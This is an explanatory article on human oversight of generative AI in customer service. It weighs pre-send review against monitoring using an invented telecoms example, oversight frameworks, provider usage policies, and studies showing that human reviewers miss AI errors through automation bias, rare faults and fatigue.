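# Human oversight of generative AI in customer service: monitoring replies and reviewing each one

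## What is human oversight of a generative system that serves customers?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. In customer service it is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of writing to continue a piece of text. Companies and public bodies use these models to answer questions about bills, deliveries, benefits and faults. Human oversight means that people watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. In pre-send review, a person reads each reply and approves, edits or rejects it before the customer sees it. In monitoring, people follow the system's behaviour over many conversations, using samples, statistics, complaints and software that flags suspicious cases, and correct the problems they find. Much of the practical difficulty is in deciding which replies need pre-send review and which need monitoring.

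### Two set-ups, and why the wording varies

A chatbot answers customers directly. The customer types a question, and within seconds the model replies, using the conversation so far and any company documents and account data available to it. In a drafting system, the model drafts a reply, and an employee sends it, edits it, or discards it and writes another. Both systems may use the same model, but only the chatbot can send a customer a reply that no employee has read.

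An invented telecoms company has an assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a month about bills, broken connections and contract changes. At five replies per conversation, it writes a million replies a month, or about 23 a minute, day and night. The assistant works as a chatbot and sends them directly to customers, though the company could show the same replies to staff as drafts instead.

Two customers of this company who type the same question about cancelling a contract will probably get differently worded answers. A language model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the everyday variation to this draw, called sampling. Suppose the model has written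 "You can" and gives "cancel" a probability of 60 per cent, "end" 30 per cent and "terminate" 10 per cent. On average, one customer in ten will read "terminate", and the model will generate the rest of that customer's sentence based on that word.

Operators can set the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero so that the software always picks the most likely one. Replies still vary. The main cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that servers process several users' requests together in batches of changing size. The batch size affects the order in which the machine adds long lists of numbers, and because computers round, a different order can give a different total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on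 which pair the machine adds first. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference that small can change which one the software picks. Engineers have since written routines whose results do not depend on the batch, which can remove this source of variation, but customers who word the same question differently will still get different answers.

One correct answer is weak evidence that the assistant will answer the same question correctly again. If it misstates the cancellation fee in one of every hundred answers to a question, a tester who asks that question twenty times has an 82 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of seeing no mistake.

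### A definition and three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

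The word "deliberate" matters because oversight has to be somebody's assigned job. An employee who happens to notice an odd reply is not an overseer, and neither is the customer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that much of the checking of general-purpose chat products is left to users, and that providers advise them to verify important information. This arrangement works badly in customer service, because a customer who asks the company what her cancellation fee is doesn't already know the answer.

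Gaube and colleagues wrote for high-risk uses and tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The division of labour they describe carries over well enough to a telecoms company, but the company needs less oversight because a wrong reply about a router's lights does less harm than a missed brain haemorrhage. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) nevertheless predicts that oversight of such less critical tasks will become more prominent as AI systems act more on their own.

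The framework has at least three layers. One is real-time oversight, which aims to stop or change individual bad outputs before they do harm. In the medical example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. At the telecoms company, an employee removes an unauthorised refund from a draft, or a supervisor takes over a live chat.

Systemic oversight deals with patterns, and corrects them by changing the system or the work around it. For example, an analyst notices over three weeks that the assistant keeps quoting last year's roaming prices, and has the old price list removed from its documents. Systemic oversight also covers fairness between groups, which Gaube and colleagues give as an example of something that overseers follow across many decisions.

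Compliance oversight enforces regulatory and contractual requirements. For example, a compliance officer might read the month's complaints, find that the assistant has been denying customers their right to withdraw from new contracts, and order that it stop handling that subject until someone fixes the fault.

The layers of oversight need to be connected. An employee who sees a wrong roaming price in a draft can correct the draft but not the price list. If she has nobody to report the error to, she will make the same correction every day while the chatbot on the company's website keeps giving other customers the wrong price.

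### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight often use the metaphor of a loop, which comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) define three roles in their usual modern sense: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Singapore's data protection authority, the PDPC, described "human-over-the-loop" as a supervisory role in its 2020 governance framework. The Spanish government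 portal datos.gob.es (2026) describes a similar role, in which people set limits and quality criteria, audit the results and can suspend the system, but do not intervene case by case.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define human oversight by the person's causal role rather than by a spatial picture. A human is in the loop if the process yields no output without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can divert it. They have no separate category for "over the loop". Instead, they divide on-the-loop oversight by time into live monitoring, periodic review that changes future behaviour, and limits that people set in advance and revise with experience. The last two cover most of what others mean by "over the loop".

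Pre-send review puts a human in the loop, while monitoring covers both human on the loop and human over the loop. Live monitoring of a chatbot offers limited control because the reply reaches the customer before a supervisor can finish reading it. The supervisor can still usefully correct the next message. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person can adjust its trigger conditions beforehand.

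Each type of human control has a drawback. Darapaneni and colleagues call in-the-loop control the strongest and the slowest, and warn that under heavy volume reviewers end up approving replies without properly checking them. On-the-loop control relies on human monitors, whose vigilance fades. Over-the-loop control can handle large volumes but detects harm to individuals late.

Baum and Laux argue that reviewing each reply before it is sent does not by itself count as oversight. Someone who must click "approve" before anything happens is part of the process, whereas oversight in their sense requires a person who is prepared and positioned to supervise that process from outside. They allow that one person may hold both roles, but say that combining them creates a risk of conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Gaube and colleagues,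 including Baum and Laux, accept that a radiologist can both use a diagnostic tool and oversee it in real time.

The stricter view is the more useful warning for customer service, because an employee who works through a queue of drafts is there to clear it. Her reading may well catch mistakes, but a company that relies on it still needs someone who isn't working through the queue to review the replies that she and the system produce together.

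Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that people use "human in the loop" to imply safety without saying what the human does, much as greenwashing implies environmental virtue. A telecoms company could apply the phrase to staff who read every reply, to contractors who once labelled training data, or to a manager who could in principle switch the assistant off. These arrangements would give customers very different protection.

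### What an overseer needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when a person with the power and position to monitor the system substantively is actively involved and improves the quality of its decisions, rather than serving as a formality. Oversight is "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. The two overlap, since the definition of "meaningful" already includes better decisions, but a company can check them separately. It can check whether a reviewer has the time, information and authority to reject a draft. To learn whether fewer wrong fees reach customers as a result, it has to count them.

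The EDPS has in mind systems that decide about benefits, credit or medical care. Many customer-service replies decide nothing, though some do, such as the refusal of a refund. The EDPS also advises that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume automation and oversee the system as if it ran alone. This advice fits drafting systems closely. If the telecoms company's staff sent 98 of every 100 drafts after a glance, the company would in effect be running an automated chatbot, even though it employs people to review the replies.

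*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as synonyms and sets out four conditions that the person overseeing the system must meet.

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A supervisor at the telecoms company has it if she can take the assistant off cancellations and write to the customers it misinformed. A "report a problem" button that feeds an inbox nobody opens is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The EDPS describes a public-sector case: Polish employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but they were overworked and some managers forbade it.
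- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know what would avert it. A reviewer with the customer's contract and the current price list beside the draft can tell whether an €80 fee is right. With the draft alone, she can judge only its tone and grammar.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to pay attention. A reviewer who has approved four hundred harmless drafts since breakfast may no longer be reading the next one, however conscientious she is.
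- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A bonus for replies sent per hour pulls the other way. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debts between 2016 and 2019, the EDPS reports that many staff processed notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume.

Small features of the job can undermine these conditions. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may be reluctant to override it. If the telecoms company requires a form to reject a draft but only one click to approve it, reviewers have a reason to approve the draft regardless of its content.

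On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. A company that names a reviewer as the responsible person, but gives her fifteen seconds per draft and no view of the contract, therefore exposes her to blame without making her morally responsible. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and the degree needed depends on the harm a wrong reply can do. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers who meet the conditions actually catch wrong replies.

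### Bias, unequal treatment and discrimination

Some of the harms an overseer looks for are differences between replies. One is unequal treatment, a systematic difference in what comparable customers from different groups receive. For example, the assistant might offer customers in one group a €10 credit after a day without service and customers in another group €7 after the same kind of fault, with the gap persisting over thousands of conversations. A difference between two customers' answers is not in itself unjust, because wording varies by chance.

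Unequal treatment becomes discrimination when it is based on a ground that the law or a stated fairness standard forbids, such as race or sex. A company that tries out a larger credit in one region for a month treats customers unequally, but where a customer lives is not usually a forbidden ground.

Discrimination is direct when someone gets worse treatment because of the protected characteristic itself, such as when an assistant offers customers less because their surnames suggest a particular ethnic origin. It is indirect when a rule or practice applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. For example, an assistant might give full repair instructions only to people who describe the fault in fluent, standard language, a test that recent immigrants would fail far more often.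 American lawyers draw a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

Darapaneni and colleagues describe a case from India that follows the indirect pattern. Shops that distribute subsidised food identified customers by fingerprint. The system held no data on caste or class, yet field surveys in two states found that between about a tenth and a third of transactions failed, mostly for the elderly, the disabled and manual labourers with worn fingerprints. The system did not use a generative model, but any service that works less well for some people's way of speaking or writing can fail in the same way.

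Implicit bias is one possible cause of such differences. In people, the term means associations that affect their judgement unintentionally. A model has implicit bias when associations shape its behaviour even though its answers to direct questions contradict them. For example, a language model may answer that a customer's name should not affect a credit, then propose smaller credits for some names than for others. Its answer to the direct question is therefore poor evidence of how it behaves.

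Removing the names may not help either. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants, using ten years of its own hiring records. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", and after the developers removed the gendered terms, it used other signs of gender. Amazon abandoned it. The tool was built for hiring and used an older kind of model, but a customer's dialect, spelling and account address also carry signs of who wrote a message.

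## Which replies should a person check before they are sent?

Checking every reply before it is sent takes a lot of staff time. At the invented telecoms company, the assistant writes a million replies a month. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each reply and has 130 hours a month for the work can check 15,600. Checking them all takes about 8,300 hours a month, or 64 reviewers. Monitoring takes far less time. Reading a sample of 4,000 whole conversations a month, at four minutes each, takes about 267 hours, or two reviewers. They see only 2 per cent of the conversations, but they spend an average of 48 seconds on each reply instead of 30.

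A reviewer can read a hundred-word reply in thirty seconds, but can rarely also check it against the customer's contract in that time. If a proper check takes two minutes, the company needs about 256 reviewers.

Reviewing every reply also makes customers wait. Even if a reviewer is always free, five replies at 30 seconds each add two and a half minutes to a conversation. The average flow of 23 replies a minute keeps about twelve reviewers busy around the clock, but customers don't arrive evenly. Suppose twelve reviewers are on duty on a Monday morning when the assistant is writing 46 replies a minute. They clear 24 a minute, so the queue grows by 22 a minute, and after an hour a new reply has to wait 55 minutes. In practice, many customers would have given up or phoned by then.

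### When the draft needs rewriting

Sixty-four reviewers are enough only if they approve nearly every draft as written. If one draft in five needs two more minutes of editing, the total review time rises to 15,000 hours a month, which requires 115 reviewers.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much editing drafts can need by comparing language models' drafts with answers that clinicians wrote to the same patient messages. The team started with 146,000 exchanges from the patient portal of a rural American hospital system. They used most of these to train models and scored the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages each.

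To score a draft, a separate language model looks in it for each sentence of the clinician's answer. The model agreed with expert annotators 96 per cent of the time. The clinician would have to add any sentence it can't find and delete any draft sentence left unmatched. Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's answer has five, and two match. One-fifth of the draft is usable, and it covers two-fifths of the answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 0.27.

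That invented draft would have scored slightly higher than the best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. The model scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages when its instructions listed the themes that clinicians usually cover. Seegmiller and colleagues take this to mean about 26 per cent less editing than writing a reply from scratch. But when they used one clinician's answer as the draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24. Competent clinicians answer the same patient differently, so a draft can score badly without being wrong.

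Some of the mismatches were more serious than differences in style. Models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in 2 per cent of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36 per cent of their answers. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer can easily miss such an omission, because every sentence in the draft may be reasonable.

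Dartmouth warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing their own replies. That is plausible, but nobody was timed in the study, and no clinician used the drafts with live patients. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians edit less than 30 per cent of the content. He also reports that colleagues already save about a quarter of their time on short messages.

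Telecoms drafts should need less rewriting than medical ones, since two employees who answer a question about a cancellation fee ought to give the same amount. A company can check this by logging how much of each draft its staff change. A low figure may mean either good drafts or inattentive reviewers, but a high one is clearer evidence of a problem with the assistant. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, classes a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly as badly designed, and unfit for use until its operator has dealt with the risks. If the telecoms company's staff are correcting one draft in five, it should fix the assistant before hiring the other 51 reviewers.

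### What a check before sending can prevent

The argument for bearing these costs is that a person can intervene before a reply takes effect. For this reason, the EDPS considers real-time oversight the kind that can matter most. Analysts who read samples find mistakes only after the replies have been sent. By the time an analyst discovers that the assistant promised a customer free cancellation, the customer may already have cancelled and received a bill for €80. If the conversation is not in the sample, the company may never discover the mistake.

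Monitoring cannot replace the protection that pre-send review gives, but that protection covers only faults that a reader can find in a single reply. A reviewer who reads an offer of a €7 credit can't tell that comparable customers in another group are getting €10. Experiments have measured how often reviewers catch even the visible faults.

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) tells departments to ensure that people validate any high-risk decision influenced by AI. Where users need an instant response and nobody can review it in real time, as with chatbots, departments should exercise human control at other stages. They should test the product fully before launch, check the live tool regularly, and give users a way to report problems and trigger a human review.

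These two instructions conflict if a chatbot starts taking high-risk decisions, for example by telling a claimant that her benefit will stop. The UK Government resolves this elsewhere in the Playbook by advising departments not to use AI on its own where it could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to reconsider using AI at all if the risk is too high even with a person validating the output. A chatbot can therefore explain how to apply for a benefit, while an official decides who receives it. The Playbook doesn't apply to a telecoms company, but the company could sensibly make the same distinction between explaining and deciding.

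Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, executives at the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, base oversight on where a system makes consequential decisions, such as those with financial, legal or health-related outcomes, in an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In their view, a chatbot that helps customers find a form needs only periodic oversight, and putting a person in the loop would cancel out its benefit. Approving a reimbursement may need a person, and for refunds they would choose an experienced customer service representative with the authority to intervene.

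### Four tests

How consequential a reply is does not settle whether checking it would help. Four tests give a more useful answer:

- how severe the harm from a wrong reply would be
- whether the company could undo it
- whether a reader could see the fault in that reply
- whether the customer can wait

If a reply could cause severe or lasting harm, that is a reason to have a person check it before it is sent. The last two tests show whether such a check is workable. A reviewer will approve a fault she can't see, and a customer who can't wait needs some other protection.

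| Reply | Harm if wrong | Can the company undo it? | Could a reader see the fault? | Can the customer wait? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | A wasted trip | Mostly | Yes, with the current hours to hand | Not for long | Send directly and monitor |
| Explanation of a bill | Payment of a charge the customer doesn't owe | Yes, by refunding it | Only with the account open | A few hours | Send directly and monitor; pass disputes to a person |
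| Refusal of a refund | Loss of money the customer is owed | Only if the error comes to light | Yes, with the contract and refund rules | A day or two | Pre-send review |
| Answer to a message suggesting distress | Possibly loss of life | Perhaps not | Partly | No | Prepared message and immediate transfer |

When customers ask about opening hours, one employee who checks the company's document every week prevents more wasted trips than a reviewer who reads the replies. The assistant takes the hours from that document, so an error there will give hundreds of customers the same wrong answer.

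It is harder to decide whether a person should check the billing explanation first. A customer asks why her bill went up by €12, and the assistant wrongly attributes the increase to roaming charges instead of an expired discount. She may pay something she doesn't owe, but the company can refund it. A reviewer would need minutes to open the account and work through the bill, and the same mistake probably affects everyone whose discount ended that month. Monitoring can reveal that pattern and allow the company to issue one correction for all of them. A person should take over if the customer disputes the explanation or if the reply would change what she owes.

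A wrong refusal can harm a customer without anyone noticing. If the assistant refuses to refund €180 for a router that never worked, the customer may assume that the company knows its own rules and drop the matter. She can wait a day for a correct answer, and a reviewer with the contract and the refund rules can judge the case. If 2,000 of the month's conversations lead to a proposed refusal and each takes five minutes to check, the checks take 167 hours, a little more than one full-time reviewer can do. The company still has to monitor refusals as a group, because a reviewer who confirms that each one follows the rules won't notice that the assistant proposes them more often for some customers than for others.

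When a customer who has fallen behind on her payments writes that she sees no reason to go on, the harm could be severe and irreversible, and holding the reply for review would leave her without an answer. People therefore have to check the reply in advance. Suitably trained staff write a short message with a crisis line number, the software sends it at once instead of having the model compose a reply, and a person joins the conversation. The main weakness is detection, because the customer may not use any of the words the software looks for.

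One reviewer may not be enough for the most serious decisions. In its checklist, the EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as the withdrawal of funds. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can judge the case without knowing each other's view, which the EDPS notes keeps one judgement from biasing the other. Both methods mean paying for two reviews, which would be excessive for a reply about a router but reasonable when a public body is about to stop someone's housing benefit.

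### What model providers require

When a company builds on a commercial model, the provider's terms of use partly determine which replies it must check. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review a high-risk recommendation before anyone gives it to an individual as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and the authority to change it. The company must also tell the individual that AI helped produce the advice or decision.

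The policy lists eleven high-risk areas. Those most likely to come up in customer service are credit, insurance claims, and eligibility for government benefits or essential services, including their suspension. A telecoms company that lets the assistant decide whom to disconnect may be using it to suspend an essential service. Explaining how a law or an investment works in general is not a high-risk recommendation, nor is applying a fixed rule where the model exercises no judgement about the person. A bank's chatbot can therefore explain how credit scores work without prior review, but a person must review a decision to turn down a loan application before the chatbot sends it.

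Where the law permits, Anthropic exempts from prior review some decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial payment doesn't qualify. It makes sense to treat refunds the same way, letting the assistant grant small ones on its own and having a person check refusals and reduced offers. A mistaken refund costs the company money, but the company can limit the loss with a cap.

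The new version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but one difference matters for drafting systems. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses the models to make a high-risk recommendation, so they also cover a tool that advises a bank's staff to refuse a loan.

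OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The examples again include credit, insurance and essential government services, but "in areas such as" leaves the list open. OpenAI also forbids companies to offer others tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It doesn't specify what reviewers of high-stakes actions must know, or make an exception for favourable decisions.

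Neither list mentions ordinary consumer refunds, so the telecoms company could probably let its assistant refuse a €180 refund for a faulty router without breaking either provider's rules, though the four tests count against doing so. The providers' rules are contract terms, separate from the legal rules on automated decisions, and a provider enforces them by restricting or ending a company's access.

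### Passing only some conversations to a person

A company that wants people to check refusals but not replies about opening hours has to sort conversations while they are in progress. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, describes several arrangements, including having a person approve each response and periodically auditing a chatbot that answers alone. A company can also combine them, leaving risky requests to people while the chatbot handles the rest.

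The Mack Institute finds it challenging to determine how many chatbots one person can oversee at once. The limit is low if a reviewer must check every reply before it is sent. If customers take two minutes to read a reply and write the next message, and she takes 30 seconds to review each reply, five conversations take up all her time. She can cover many more if the system alerts her only when it is uncertain, which the Mack Institute considers ideal. Alternatively, a second chatbot can monitor the conversation and alert her.

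This arrangement depends on a good measure of uncertainty. One common method has the model answer the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. If it gives a cancellation fee of €80 six times and €60 four times, the software passes the question to a person. But if the assistant is using last year's price list, it will answer €80 all ten times, the software will record perfect agreement, and the customer will get the wrong fee. A second chatbot that checks the answer against the same list will also miss the error.

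The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. They often can't assess the limits of their own abilities, and even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way to pass the case to a person. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British National Health Service scheme. In 2018 the health-care regulator raised concerns that the chatbot had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. The chatbot had also suggested that a woman with a breast lump might have "hysteria". It gave medical advice and predates today's language models, but a customer-service assistant can fail in the same way if it classes an urgent message as routine, because no employee then gets the chance to correct the mistake.

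Better reviewers can't catch faults in conversations the software doesn't pass to them. Suppose 2,000 of the telecoms company's 200,000 monthly conversations contain a serious fault. The software passes 10,000 conversations to people, including 1,200 (60 per cent) of the faulty ones. Reading them at four minutes each takes five reviewers. Even if those five never make a mistake, 800 faulty conversations go unchecked. The company could set the software to pass on 40,000 conversations instead, which would probably catch more of the faults but would take about 21 reviewers.

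Where the stakes are high, it is safer not to rely on the system's confidence. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official whenever someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. That alert depends on the facts of the case, so it works however confident the system is. At the telecoms company, engineers can prevent the assistant from closing a refund request as refused, so that every refusal has to go through an employee. Customers should be able to ask for a person at any point, because some will notice a mistake that the software has missed.

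The employees who receive these cases also need time to deal with them. The EDPS recommends in its checklist that they have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work. If the number of transfers doubles after a price rise, the company has to add staff or let customers wait longer.

The software will miss some faulty conversations. In the example above, 800 of the 190,000 conversations it did not pass on were faulty, or about one in 240. The company will find these only if people also read some of those 190,000.

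## Do human reviewers catch wrong replies?

A person who reads a faulty reply may still approve it. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already edit AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with a draft reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

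Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four AI drafts that each contained an error. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one addressed all four. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error. Seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. A company that treats edits as proof of careful checking would wrongly count those physicians as careful.

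In a survey afterwards, 95 per cent of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90 per cent trustworthy and 75 per cent safe to use. Yet all but one of the physicians had sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. Reviewers' opinions of the drafts are a poor guide to how many errors they miss.

The figures are imprecise because there were so few participants. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be between 43 and 82 per cent. The physicians weren't answering real patients, and they may read more carefully when they are. They all worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would make when writing their own replies. The miss rate could also be higher in practice, because people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer, and more than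 a fifth of these drafts were faulty, far more than a usable system should produce. A telecoms company can treat the result as a warning that reviewers miss errors, but not as an estimate of how many its own employees would miss. Checking a fee against a price list is easier than spotting ketoacidosis, but the employee who does it has less training and probably more drafts to review.

The missed blood clot, the missed ketoacidosis and the missing question about pregnancy in Dartmouth's example were all errors of omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted legal drafting, points out that a reader can check a false statement against the record but can find an omission only by redoing the work. A customer-service draft might quote the correct cancellation fee but leave out that the customer can still cancel for free because she is within her withdrawal period.

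Clinicians in live pilots have used AI drafts sparingly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use and a near-universal need for edits. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Clinicians discarded many drafts, but these figures don't show whether those were the faulty ones.

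### Telling faults apart and being ready to flag them

Two reviewers can miss the same number of faulty drafts, one because she can't tell them from sound drafts and the other because she doubts many drafts but flags only those she is certain are faulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these causes using signal detection theory, which describes how people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence. They use "sensitivity" for the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and "response bias" for the readiness to report an error on given evidence.

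The theory assumes that every reply gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Faulty replies arouse more of it on average, but the two kinds overlap: some sound replies look odd, and some faulty ones look fine. She flags any reply that exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

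d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the catch rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose a reviewer at the telecoms company reads 10,000 replies, of which 2 per cent, or 200, are faulty. With a catch rate of 60 per cent, she catches 120 faulty replies and misses 80. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, she also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound replies, so only 120 of her 610 flags, about one in five, are correct. Her d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.9. Her c is about 0.7, and the positive sign means she is reluctant to flag.

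If a reviewer's manager tells her to be stricter, she may lower her threshold for flagging replies without getting better at telling faulty replies from sound ones. In the table, d′, which measures that ability, stays at 1.9 and only the threshold changes.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
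| Laxer | 33% | 1% | 67 | 133 | 98 | 41% |
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 120 | 80 | 490 | 20% |
| Stricter | 81% | 15% | 161 | 39 | 1,470 | 10% |

The stricter reviewer catches 41 more faults than the one in the example but also raises 980 more false alarms. To catch more faults without raising more false alarms, a reviewer needs a higher d′, which usually comes from better information or more knowledge.

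Which threshold is best depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule. If correct decisions carry no value of their own, it reduces to this: the reviewer should flag a reply when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty reply as from a sound one, where

β = (share of sound replies ÷ share of faulty replies) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

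With 2 per cent of replies faulty, the first factor is 49. The reviewer in the example has the right threshold if a miss costs about 13 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss instead costs €80 and a false alarm €1, she should flag far more readily, catching 89 per cent of the faults and flagging 24 per cent of the sound replies. That would cut the total cost of her mistakes from €6,890 to about €4,200. But 93 per cent of her flags would be wrong, so her manager might still think she was doing badly.

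### Rare faults and long shifts

The first factor in the rule also helps to explain why people miss rare things. When faults are rare, an oddity is more likely to be harmless, so reviewers demand more evidence before they flag it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, a simplified version of baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. In further experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a shift in the threshold, with no loss of sensitivity.

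Searching a picture differs from reading a paragraph, so the 30 per cent doesn't apply to customer service, though the effect probably runs in the same direction. As a company improves its assistant, reviewers see fewer faults and so are likely to miss a larger share of those that remain.

Attention also fades with time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second. The task is more like a supervisor monitoring many live chats than an employee who has to act on every draft. Gaube and colleagues also single out long periods of passive monitoring as work that people are poorly suited to.

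### When the draft sways the reader

Rarity and tiredness would affect a reviewer whoever had written the replies, but automation bias comes from believing that a machine has already done the work. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

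Part of that drop could reflect the loss of good advice. To isolate the harm done by bad advice, an experiment needs a group that gets no advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) included one in a study of tutors and lay people judging tutoring tasks. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes than those who saw the wrong one. Expertise helped only modestly. When shown only the AI's wrong label, tutors went wrong 66 per cent of the time and lay people 76 per cent.

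Fluent text from a language model can mislead trained readers too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower after adjustment. The comparison was again with correct advice, but the result suggests that a training course is not enough protection.

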